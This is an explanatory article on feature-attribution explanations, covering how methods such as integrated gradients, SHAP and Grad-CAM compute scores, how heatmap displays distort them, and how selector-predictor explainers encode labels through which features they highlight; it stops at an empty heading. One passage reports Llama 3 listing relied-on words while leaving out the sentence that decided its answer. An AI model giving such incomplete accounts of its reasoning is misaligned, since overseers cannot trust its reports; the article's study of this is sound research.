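# What machines can read in feature-attribution explanations and people cannot

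## What is a feature attribution, and what can be learned from one?

A feature attribution is a set of scores for one prediction of a machine-learning model. Each score measures how much one part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) counted towards the prediction. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Developers use attributions to find faults in their models, and a product can show them to people who must act on a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) opens with a doctor who sees that a program suggested flu because the patient sneezes and has a headache, and that the lack of fatigue counted against flu.

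People make attributions for readers like that doctor, but the scores are numbers, so a second program can take them as input just as easily. Trained programs can extract signals that people miss in attributions, and people also see meaning in the scores that isn't there. Explaining this difference requires an account of what the scores are and a way to state how much a particular reader can learn from a signal.

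### From a prediction to a set of scores

A trained classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called input features, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, three per pixel. Training fixes the constants inside the function, called weights. A feature attribution describes how much each feature contributed to a given class score for a given input, with those weights held fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, describes the attribution as a vector with one signed entry per feature, positive where the feature raised the score and negative where it lowered it.

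For a linear function, multiplication is enough. Let a classifier compute

score = 3a − 2b + 0.5c

and let the input be a = 1, b = 2, c = 4. Contributions need a point of comparison, the baseline, and here it is an input of all zeros, which has a score of 0. Then a contributes 3 × 1 = 3, b contributes −2 × 2 = −4, and c contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. They add up to 1, which is the score. The weights alone would rank the features differently: a has the largest weight, but b did the most to move this particular score.

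Deep networks have no such fixed weight per feature, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The standard methods differ in what they use instead.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat the network as if it were linear near the input. The gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly, serves as the weight. In the worked example, the gradient is (3, −2, 0.5) for every input. The gradient measures sensitivity, which can be zero even when a feature mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x is the only input that could have changed the output.

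Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat case, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. For image networks, the usual baseline is a black image, where the output is close to zero.

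*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, passes a picture through layers of grids called feature maps. Each map responds to some visual pattern and roughly preserves its location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map in the last of these layers, which gives one weight per map. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and sets any negative values in the sum to zero. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the image. This stretching produces the smooth blobs of a typical Grad-CAM overlay.

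LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The function's coefficients are the scores, and LIME limits their number so that the list is short enough for a person to read.

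*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Its method, SHAP, reveals features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. Each added feature roughly doubles the computation needed for an exact result, so software usually approximates it. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If the means in the worked example are all zero, SHAP returns (3, −4, 2) again. If they are (1, 1, 2), it returns (0, −2, 1) for the same model and input.

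Like SHAP, integrated gradients depends on the point of comparison, or baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the product of two features at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½; with (1, 0), it gives everything to the second feature. Both answers are correct for the comparison they make. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline zero, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first number, while the average over orders splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, grant that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

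Axioms, which are formal requirements such as completeness, narrow the choice of attribution method. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They prove four characterisations that do single it out, each within a stated class of methods. In practice, methods disagree widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The chapter *Saliency Maps* of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows explanations for a photograph of a dog with a book, which a network classified as a greyhound. Two gradient methods highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights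 only the book, and there is no record of the true contributions to check them against.

### When the numbers become colours

People usually see a picture rather than the scores themselves, and the picture depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. The table shows how some common treatments convert the contributions 3, −4 and 2 to values from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

| Treatment | a (3) | b (−4) | c (2) |
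|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the sign, divide by the largest | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop the sign, cap at 2.5, divide by the largest | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Set negative scores to zero, divide by the largest | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Keep the sign, stretch from lowest to highest | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

Dropping the sign makes b the brightest feature, even though it counted against the class. Setting negative scores to zero turns b black. Stretching the scale does too, but a feature with no influence would then appear at 0.57, much brighter than b.

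These treatments are ordinary. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values and then keep only the largest of a pixel's three colour scores. Grad-CAM removes negative totals by design. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found the sign worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white, because a positive gradient there is a positive signal for the class. They also cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black.

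The plotting recipe in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every score below the 80th percentile to the lowest value and every score above the 99th to the highest, so 80 per cent of pixels share one shade and only 19 per cent keep their own score. A code listing in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) averages over the colour channels, blurs the strongest region, mixes it with a fainter copy of the rest, and lays the coloured result half-transparent over the photograph. Rounding removes further detail. On a scale of 256 shades that runs from 0 to 4, scores of 3 and 3.001 get the same shade.

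Some treatments also add things to the map. Several methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, as the linear example does, and Smilkov and colleagues point out two side effects. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier relied on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the map even when the gradients have no such edge.

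### Values, mask and scores

An explanation can carry more than one kind of information. Suppose a display keeps the two features with the largest contributions in the worked example, a and b, and hides the third, c. The reader then has the values of the highlighted features, a = 1 and b = 2, which are the same kind of evidence the classifier had. The reader also has the mask, which is the pattern of kept and hidden features. If the display prints the exact scores, 3 and −4, the reader has those too.

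The mask is informative even with every value blanked out. If c is absent, anyone who knows the display's rule can infer that its contribution had a magnitude of at most 3. In an image, the position of the highlighted patch may be enough to tell one class from another, and a program that selects features can convey the label through which ones it selects.

Because of completeness, exact scores from integrated gradients add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Scores of 3, −4 and 2, for example, give a difference of 1. A program can add up 150,528 scores instantly, but a person looking at a heatmap cannot. If the signs are removed, a program can't recover the difference either, because the sizes 3, 4 and 2 are consistent with eight different totals between −9 and 9.

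### Information that is there and information a reader can use

Mutual information is information theory's standard measure of how much knowing a signal X reduces uncertainty about a target Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An explanation that identifies which of two equally likely classes is correct has 1 bit of mutual information with the class, while one that leaves the odds unchanged has none.

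A measure of how much a map reveals needs a target, such as the true label or the features the model relied on. A map may reveal a lot about one and little about the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output using the explanation.

A theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what computation can do for a signal. For any function t,

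$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

or in words: no processing of a signal adds information about its source. A map that software derives from an image and a fixed model can therefore hold no more about the true label than the image does. There is a loophole of some practical weight. If a developer requests the map for the class already known to be correct, the label itself has entered the calculation, and the map can carry information about it that the image lacks.

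Mutual information takes no account of effort. It is the right measure for a reader with unlimited computing power, and no such reader exists. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that reader with a stated class of readers, V, which contains every way of turning the signal into a prediction that readers of this kind have at their disposal. A reader f in the class takes the signal and gives a probability to each possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one: certainty costs 0 bits, 50 per cent costs 1 bit, 10 per cent about 3.3. Usable information is the fall in the best achievable average loss when the signal becomes available:

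$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X), \qquad H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

The symbol ∅ means no signal, which leaves a reader able to do little except state how common each answer is. The definition requires that readers be free to ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

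Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption, and their example can be adapted to a label. Suppose one of two equally likely labels is padded with a long string of random digits and encrypted with RSA, a cipher with a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption. The padding prevents a reader from encrypting both labels and seeing which one matches. The encrypted text determines the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A reader with the private key can predict the label with zero loss, so the usable information for that reader is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A reader who has neither the key nor the computing power to break the cipher can do no better than 50 per cent accuracy, so the loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. The same gap can arise without encryption. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*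 (2026) gives the example of a signal that encodes the target in a highly nonlinear form, which can contain a lot of total information but little that is usable by a reader limited to linear functions.

The quantity is easy to estimate for programs. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model with the signal and another with a blank in its place, then compare their losses on examples neither has seen. They can also test one part of the signal at a time. In a well-known hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information that the language model BERT could use. The same procedure would work for the values, mask and scores of an attribution. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to what a signal adds beyond something the reader already has, which suits a heatmap shown beside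 its photograph.

The definition is harder to apply to people, because nobody can write down the class V for a radiologist. It also refers to the best performance that a class of readers can reach, and participants who have seen ten heatmaps may do much worse than they would after a month of practice. Some of any measured gap between a person and a program that has trained on thousands of explanations may therefore come from the difference in training.

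The definition explains why redrawing a map can help. Suppose a patch has a brightness of 0.50 whenever the model predicts a cat and 0.51 whenever it predicts a dog, and the two predictions are equally common. The map then holds 1 bit of information about the prediction, but a viewer who can only distinguish shades at least 0.05 apart can use none of it. Stretching the scale so that 0.50 becomes black and 0.51 becomes white lets the viewer use the whole bit. The mutual information stays the same because the stretch is reversible.

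Capping can have a similar effect, but it discards the exact sizes of the largest scores, so mutual information can fall but cannot rise. A viewer who saw a nearly black picture before capping sees shapes afterward, though those shapes may not improve anyone's predictions. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, for visual coherence and for how well they separated two objects in one picture, and did not test what viewers could predict from them.

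### Three failures

A reader may fail to learn something from an explanation because the explanation doesn't contain it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of which patches were present or absent cannot express it. The reader needs another kind of explanation, because better colours in the display or more practice reading it would not add the missing information.

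In other cases the information is present but the reader does not extract it. Examples are the total of 150,528 scores and the patch that differs by 0.01. A new display, training, or a program that reads the scores and reports the result may solve this. Information is machine-visible when a trained program can use it and the people tested could not.

A reader may also extract something false. Someone who sees the worked example without its signs will find b highlighted most strongly and may conclude that it counted for the class, when it was the only feature that counted against it. Usable information does not measure this kind of error, because the best reader in a class can always ignore a misleading signal, though real readers often don't. Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when the model with the input gives the correct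 answer a lower probability than the model without it. The equivalent for people is a participant who predicts worse with the heatmap than without, and an experiment can detect this only if some participants see no heatmap. A false belief about why the model made its decision is harder to detect, since the viewer's predictions may still be correct.

When people can't extract information from an explanation, testing a program on the same explanation can help show whether the information is there. If the program succeeds, the information was there. If it also fails, the information is probably absent, though a more capable program might still find it. The encrypted label, for example, is fully contained in the text, but no program in ordinary use could recover it.

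## How can the choice of highlighted features give the answer away?

Someone had to encrypt the label in the RSA example, but a code can also arise without anyone intending it when two models train together, one choosing which features to show and the other predicting the label from them. The explanation is then encoding the label, which means that its choice of features conveys the label beyond what their values reveal.

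### A selector and a predictor

Speed is the main reason to train such a pair. LIME and SHAP run the model on hundreds or thousands of altered inputs for every prediction they explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) reports that SHAP took 6,389 minutes to explain 2,500 photographs of the retina. REAL-X, a method that trains a selector, took about half a minute to explain the same photographs, after 3,611 minutes of training.

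The selector takes the whole input x and returns a mask s, with a 1 for each feature to show and a 0 for each feature to hide. A masking step, m(x, s), replaces the hidden features with a marker that cannot occur as a real value. The predictor receives the result and gives a probability to each possible label y. Training adjusts both models to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\right]$$

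The first term is higher when the predictor gives the correct label a high probability. R(s) grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that two popular methods, L2X and INVASE, fit this form. INVASE uses the penalty, while L2X fixes the maximum number of features in advance.

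This objective doesn't require the shown values to be evidence for the label. The selector has the whole input, so it can work out the label itself, and the predictor receives the mask along with the values. Any regular link between masks and labels raises the first term. Because the two models are trained together, the predictor learns whatever link the selector happens to produce, but a person looking at the highlighted features doesn't know that link.

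### Commas, full stops and beer reviews

Researchers noticed the problem early in text classification, where the selected words are called a rationale. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a selector that shows only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The rationale is as short as possible and the predictor is always right, whatever the word is. They call such rationales degenerate. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, describe a version in which a selected comma means one class and a selected full stop means the other.

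These cases are invented, but Yu and colleagues found something similar in trained models. One negative review described a beer as cloudy, full of sediment and like swamp water. A variant of their system, whose selector also receives a predicted label, highlighted a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. It did not highlight "pretty gross", which was also in the review.

Their accuracy figures support the same conclusion. On reviews of a beer's appearance, this variant's predictor reached 87.0 per cent from the selected words, against 87.1 per cent for a model with the full text. A separate model, trained on the words the selector had left out, reached 85.8 per cent. With random selection, the figures were 74.3 per cent from the selected words and 83.1 per cent from the rest. A code in the trained selector's choice of words would explain how it could leave out at least as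 much evidence as a random one while its predictor was far more accurate.

To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add a third model that predicts the label from the unselected words, and training rewards the selector when that model does badly. Accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6 per cent. However, the main predictor's accuracy also fell, from 87.0 to 85.3 per cent, and the method requires training a third model against the other two.

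Chang and colleagues use a different contest. To find evidence for the positive class, one selector picks words from positive texts and a second picks words from negative texts, while a third model estimates which selector made a given selection. Training rewards the second selector when the third model attributes its selections to the first. Commas occur in both kinds of text, so the second selector can easily copy a comma code, and using one doesn't help the first. A word like "delicious" is harder to copy because few negative reviews contain it. The proof that this works treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently of one another within each class, so it doesn't cover a code that depends on word order, such as selecting the first word for one class and the last word for the other.

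### One pixel out of 784

The clearest demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to show its predictor a single pixel per image, and the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. A model given all 784 pixels was correct 97.8 per cent of the time.

The position of a single highlighted pixel can identify any of ten digits, even though its brightness can't distinguish them well. Choosing one of 784 positions can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and a label with ten equally likely values needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Ten positions are enough, one for each digit. With two pixels there are 306,936 possible pairs, or about 18.2 bits.

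Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours this. Suppose that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as classes. The selector can then classify the input and show feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on, while the predictor looks up the class from the feature's position. One feature is enough for perfect accuracy, and showing more would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution never shows more than one. When the input leaves some doubt about the label, each mask can stand for a list of class probabilities, such as 70 per cent for a 4 and 30 per cent for a 9. Representing many different lists may take more than one feature.

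A second proof concerns features that only decide which other features matter. One example is predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, an image of the heart is the best guide to the patient's risk; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value, show the appropriate image and hide the troponin. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so its prediction is no worse, and the explanation is one feature shorter. The best solution under the objective therefore leaves troponin out for every patient, even though it matters for all of them.

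Both proofs describe the best possible solution, which training doesn't always reach. In three artificial datasets where one feature decided which others counted, INVASE should never have shown the deciding feature, but it did so in 38 to 47 per cent of cases. The paper attributes this to incomplete training. An encoding method can therefore look better than its objective would make it if training falls short of the best solution.

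### An evaluator that never learns the code

The predictor's accuracy cannot reveal encoding, since the predictor has learned the code. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, as follows:

1. Take a labelled training example and toss a fair coin for each feature. Hide the feature if the coin comes up tails.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the label from what remains.
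3. Repeat with new examples and new coin tosses until the predictions stop improving.
4. Give the evaluator the features that an explanation selected, and measure how well it predicts the label from them.

The coin tosses don't depend on the input, so the pattern of hidden features during training carries no information about the label. The evaluator can improve only by learning what the visible values imply. If a test retrained its evaluator on the explanations, the evaluator would also learn how the choice of features encodes the label. Some benchmarks have this weakness.

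REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. Its predictor learns from randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns which features to show it. The next table gives the accuracy on handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains its selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
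| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that training the predictor separately, rather than some other detail of the optimisation, makes most of the difference. On chest X-rays, half labelled normal and half labelled as showing an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent and BASE-X's from 74.3 to 51.7.

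EVAL-X is itself a trained model and can be wrong. A check on artificial data with 11 features compared it with separate models trained for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. The scores from the two approaches differed by at most 0.027 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and REAL-X came first either way. Images are harder to check. During training, a coin toss decides whether each of an image's 784 pixels stays visible. About 392 do, give or take a few dozen, so EVAL-X is almost never trained on an image with only one visible pixel. Its score of 11.4 per cent for L2X is plausible for a single pixel, but such images are very different from those it was trained on.

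REAL-X is somewhat less accurate than a model given the full image, and it selects more irrelevant features than INVASE. In one artificial dataset, 10.7 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant, against 1.3 per cent for INVASE, though REAL-X always included the deciding feature.

### When the label helps to choose the features

Answers can also leak into explanations without a jointly trained pair. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM compute scores for one chosen class. If that class is the true label, the loophole in the data-processing inequality applies to them.

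Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove the point with a counterexample. Let x₁ be a random number between 0 and 1, let x₂ always be ½, and let the label be 1 with a probability equal to the average of x₁ and x₂. The explanation may show only one feature. Suppose x₁ is 0.2, so the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the true label is 1, then x₁ is evidence against it, so the method shows x₂ instead. Since x₂ never changes, a reader who sees only x₂ puts the probability of the true label at 50 per cent, higher than the 35 per cent they would get from both features. If the true label is 0, x₁ is evidence for it, so the method shows x₁. The reader then puts the probability of the true label at 65 per cent, the same as with both features.

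The reader's probability for the true label is therefore never lower than with the full input and is sometimes higher. Averaged over all inputs, the reader predicts the label better from one feature than from two, which is impossible if the explanation method has no access to the label. An ideal version of EVAL-X would credit the explanation for this improvement, because the reader in the example uses only the displayed value and has no information about the selection rule.

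The effect also appeared in real data, in tests of seven such methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. The tests used an evaluator trained on random masks. When the chosen class was the true label, many of the methods highlighted features that predicted the label better than the whole input did. Evaluator error could explain some of this. But methods that cannot leak the label in this way beat the full-input score only occasionally and by a little, so leakage is the more likely cause of most of the excess.

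Choosing the predicted class avoids this problem on average, because the prediction depends only on the input, but an individual explanation can still mislead. In another of their examples, two features are each 0 or 1, and class 1 is certain when the first is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise its probability is 50 per cent. The method shows only the first feature whenever that feature is 1. For the input (1, 1), the reader sees that the first feature is 1 and knows that the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so class 1 seems 75 per cent likely when its actual probability is 50 per cent. Highlights could mislead a clinician in the same way if they leave out passages in a patient's notes that are evidence against the predicted outcome.

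SHAP-KL, their alternative, credits a feature for bringing the probabilities of all the classes closer to those the model gives for the full input. It took about as long to run as SHAP. When the older methods used the predicted class, the new family of methods did best on the retinal photographs, about as well as Grad-CAM on the heart recordings, and slightly worse than LIME on the discharge summaries. The authors also see a use for single-class scores, for example to find which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. The class is then the same for every input, so choosing it reveals nothing about the model's prediction. They point out that a careful user of such scores in ordinary classification would have to read the explanation for every class, which they think may be too much to expect.

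### A definition of encoding

So far the code has been easy to recognise once someone pointed it out. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general test. Let v be the set of features that an explanation shows, let u be their values, and let E be 1 when the selector chooses exactly v and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

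$$P(y \mid x_v = u,\; E = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = u)$$

The right side is what the shown values imply about the label, and the left side is what they imply once you also know that the selector chose to show them.

One of their examples makes the difference easy to calculate. The features a, b and c are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9; if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and always hides c. If it shows a = 1, the probability that the label is 1, given only that value, is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). A reader who knows the selector's rule can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. Because the two probabilities differ, the explanation encodes, even though the feature it shows is relevant. The chest-pain explanation without troponin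 has the same structure.

When the two sides are equal, the explanation is called "what you see is what you get". The displayed values contain everything the explanation reveals about the label, so the reader doesn't need to know anything about the selector. An explanation can pass this test without being good. For example, a display that always shows c passes but gives no information about the label.

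The remedy of Yu and colleagues also fails on this example. When the selector shows a because c is 1, the hidden b and c carry no information about the label, so a third model trained on the hidden features would not detect the problem.

EVAL-X does better, but not well enough. The table gives the average loss, in bits, that a perfect evaluator of this kind would have in the example for four ways of selecting features, where lower is better.

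| Features shown | Average loss | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b counts | 0.47 | No |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Always a | 0.88 | No |
| Always c | 1.00 | No |

The selection with the best score doesn't encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general. But that selection shows two features. If the developer allows only one, to keep the explanation simple, the encoding selection scores best.

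REAL-X gave the answer away through its choice of features in a test on images made of four patches. A colour patch determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture supplied the label, dog or cat. Limited to selecting one patch, REAL-X showed the picture that supplied the label and hid the colour patch for every image. In simulated data, it followed the same pattern for at least 80 per cent of inputs. Training the predictor on random masks had removed crude codes, such as one pixel position per digit, but not this subtler one.

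Their own method, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a constant times the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the shown values. In the coin example the mutual information is about 0.15 bits. With the constant at 20, as in their experiments, the encoding selection's score drops from −0.64 to about −3.6. A selection that doesn't encode can never score below −1 here, which is the score for knowing only that the two labels are equally common, so any lower score is a sign of encoding. The guarantee holds only if the constant is large enough and the estimates are accurate. To get the estimates, a developer has to train another model to predict the selector's choices. The constant multiplies any error that model makes, so an explanation that doesn't encode can fail the test.

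Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by a language model. They gave Llama 3 short reviews in which one adjective described the writer's day and another described a film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The researchers asked the model to judge the film and to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases it listed the correct adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective was correct. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78 (in units where the floor is −0.69), well into the range that indicates encoding.

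No one had trained Llama 3 together with a predictor, so joint training isn't necessary for encoding. But the evidence covers only one model from 2024, one prompt and reviews built from two templates. A person asked the same question might also list only the adjective, assuming the rest was obvious.

### Choosing features without seeing the others

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) set a stricter standard, under which a selection must also reveal nothing extra about the hidden features. In their example, two features are each 0 or 1 and the label is their sum.

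| Features | What the explanation shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | The first is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | The second is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The second is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each display occurs for only one input, so a reader who knows the scheme can recover both features and the label, even though the displays show fewer than one feature on average.

The authors prove that a selector avoids such leakage if and only if the probability of choosing a mask depends on the shown values alone:

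$$P(\text{mask} \mid x_{\text{shown}}) = P(\text{mask} \mid x_{\text{shown}},\, x_{\text{hidden}},\, y)$$

The scheme in the table fails because its choice of which feature to highlight depends on the hidden first feature. It shows "the second is 1" for the input (0, 1) but not for (1, 1).

Ordinary lists of top features fail too. In the linear example, if c had been 10, its contribution would have risen to 5 and it would have replaced a in the list. The choice to show a and b therefore depended on the hidden value of c.

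Oosterhuis and colleagues measured leakage in a small problem with ten binary features. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit. TabNet showed only two features but perfectly predicted a label that depends on all ten.

The paper's method, SUWR, prevents leakage by starting with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector receives only the features revealed so far and either stops or reveals more, and it can never hide a feature again. Since hidden values never reach the selector, they can't influence its choices, and the paper proves that no leakage is possible. In the coin example, SUWR could reveal c first and then a or b, depending on the value of c, and the reader would see both c and the feature chosen.

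The selector has to make its first choice without seeing any feature values, so it follows the same rule for every input. If any combination of feature values can occur, a leak-free explanation limited to one feature can't adapt its choice to the input. This severely restricts the short, individual explanations that people find convenient. Explanations can also contain irrelevant features, which have to stay because later choices may have depended on them. In one artificial dataset, 20 per cent of the features SUWR showed were irrelevant, against 10 per cent for INVASE and 42 per cent for REAL-X. SUWR also has to run its selector at every step, which is slow for large inputs unless each step reveals several features. On small images of clothing, SUWR revealed nine pixels at a time and achieved higher accuracy than REAL-X. The guarantee against leaks applies to a predictor that works only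 from the revealed features, so SUWR doesn't explain an existing classifier that uses the whole image.

### Can people understand the result?

All these guarantees are about probabilities and what an ideal reader could infer. Two of the studies also asked people about the explanations, in limited ways.

Yu and colleagues showed people beer reviews with the words chosen by a selector removed, and asked them to guess whether each review was positive. People were right 63.5 per cent of the time with an earlier selector–predictor method and 58.0 per cent with Yu and colleagues' full system, where random guessing would give about 50. They said the remaining words weren't enough to judge by in 43.5 per cent of cases with the earlier method and 54.0 per cent with the full system. The full system had therefore left less behind that people could use. The participants never saw the selected words by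 themselves, so the test can't show what they would have learned from them.

To evaluate REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists strongly agreed that REAL-X was the best of the four. But they judged how useful the regions looked, and the researchers did not measure how accurately the radiologists could diagnose from them.

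There is even less evidence on this point for the other remedies. The SUWR paper presents example images, including one of a handbag that the predictor recognised from three patches on its edges and one empty patch above it. The proof guarantees that the predictor used only those patches, but it doesn't show a viewer why an empty patch should point to a handbag.

Puli and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that highlighting words in the input cannot show what a model infers from them. They imagine a model that correctly answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. An explanation could highlight the name of the event and the phrase about her debut, without any encoding. To understand the answer, a person would also need to know that the model had inferred the year 2024, which does not appear in the question.

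## Do automatic tests reward signals that people cannot see?

When a selector hides some features of the inputs a predictor trains on, the predictor can learn a code. Some standard tests of attribution methods also train a classifier on inputs with missing features, so a code can affect the test as well as the explanation.

### Delete, fill and measure

Developers often compare attribution methods with removal-based tests. For images, such a test has four steps:

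1. Compute a map for every image and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Delete a share of the pixels, such as 10 per cent, from the top of the ranking.
3. Fill the gaps, for example with the average colour of the dataset.
4. Measure a classifier's accuracy on the altered images, then repeat with larger shares.

If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, deleting pixels from the top of the ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Some tests delete from the bottom instead, in which case accuracy should remain high. Others track the probability of a single class as pixels are removed or restored, which gives the deletion and insertion curves that Sarpong and Commey call a standard evaluation tool.

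Early versions used the classifier being explained for step 4. That classifier had not been trained on photographs full of grey holes, so its accuracy could collapse for that reason alone. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. Their classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A classifier trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

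Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new classifier for every attribution method and every share of deleted pixels. Three common methods did poorly: gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. On three datasets and at every share, deleting the pixels these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones, although all three methods had seemed to work when the classifier was not retrained.

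SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, also did worse than random. The related methods SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps, did far better. Both tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels scattered across the image. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for this success to future research.

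### The outline of the gap

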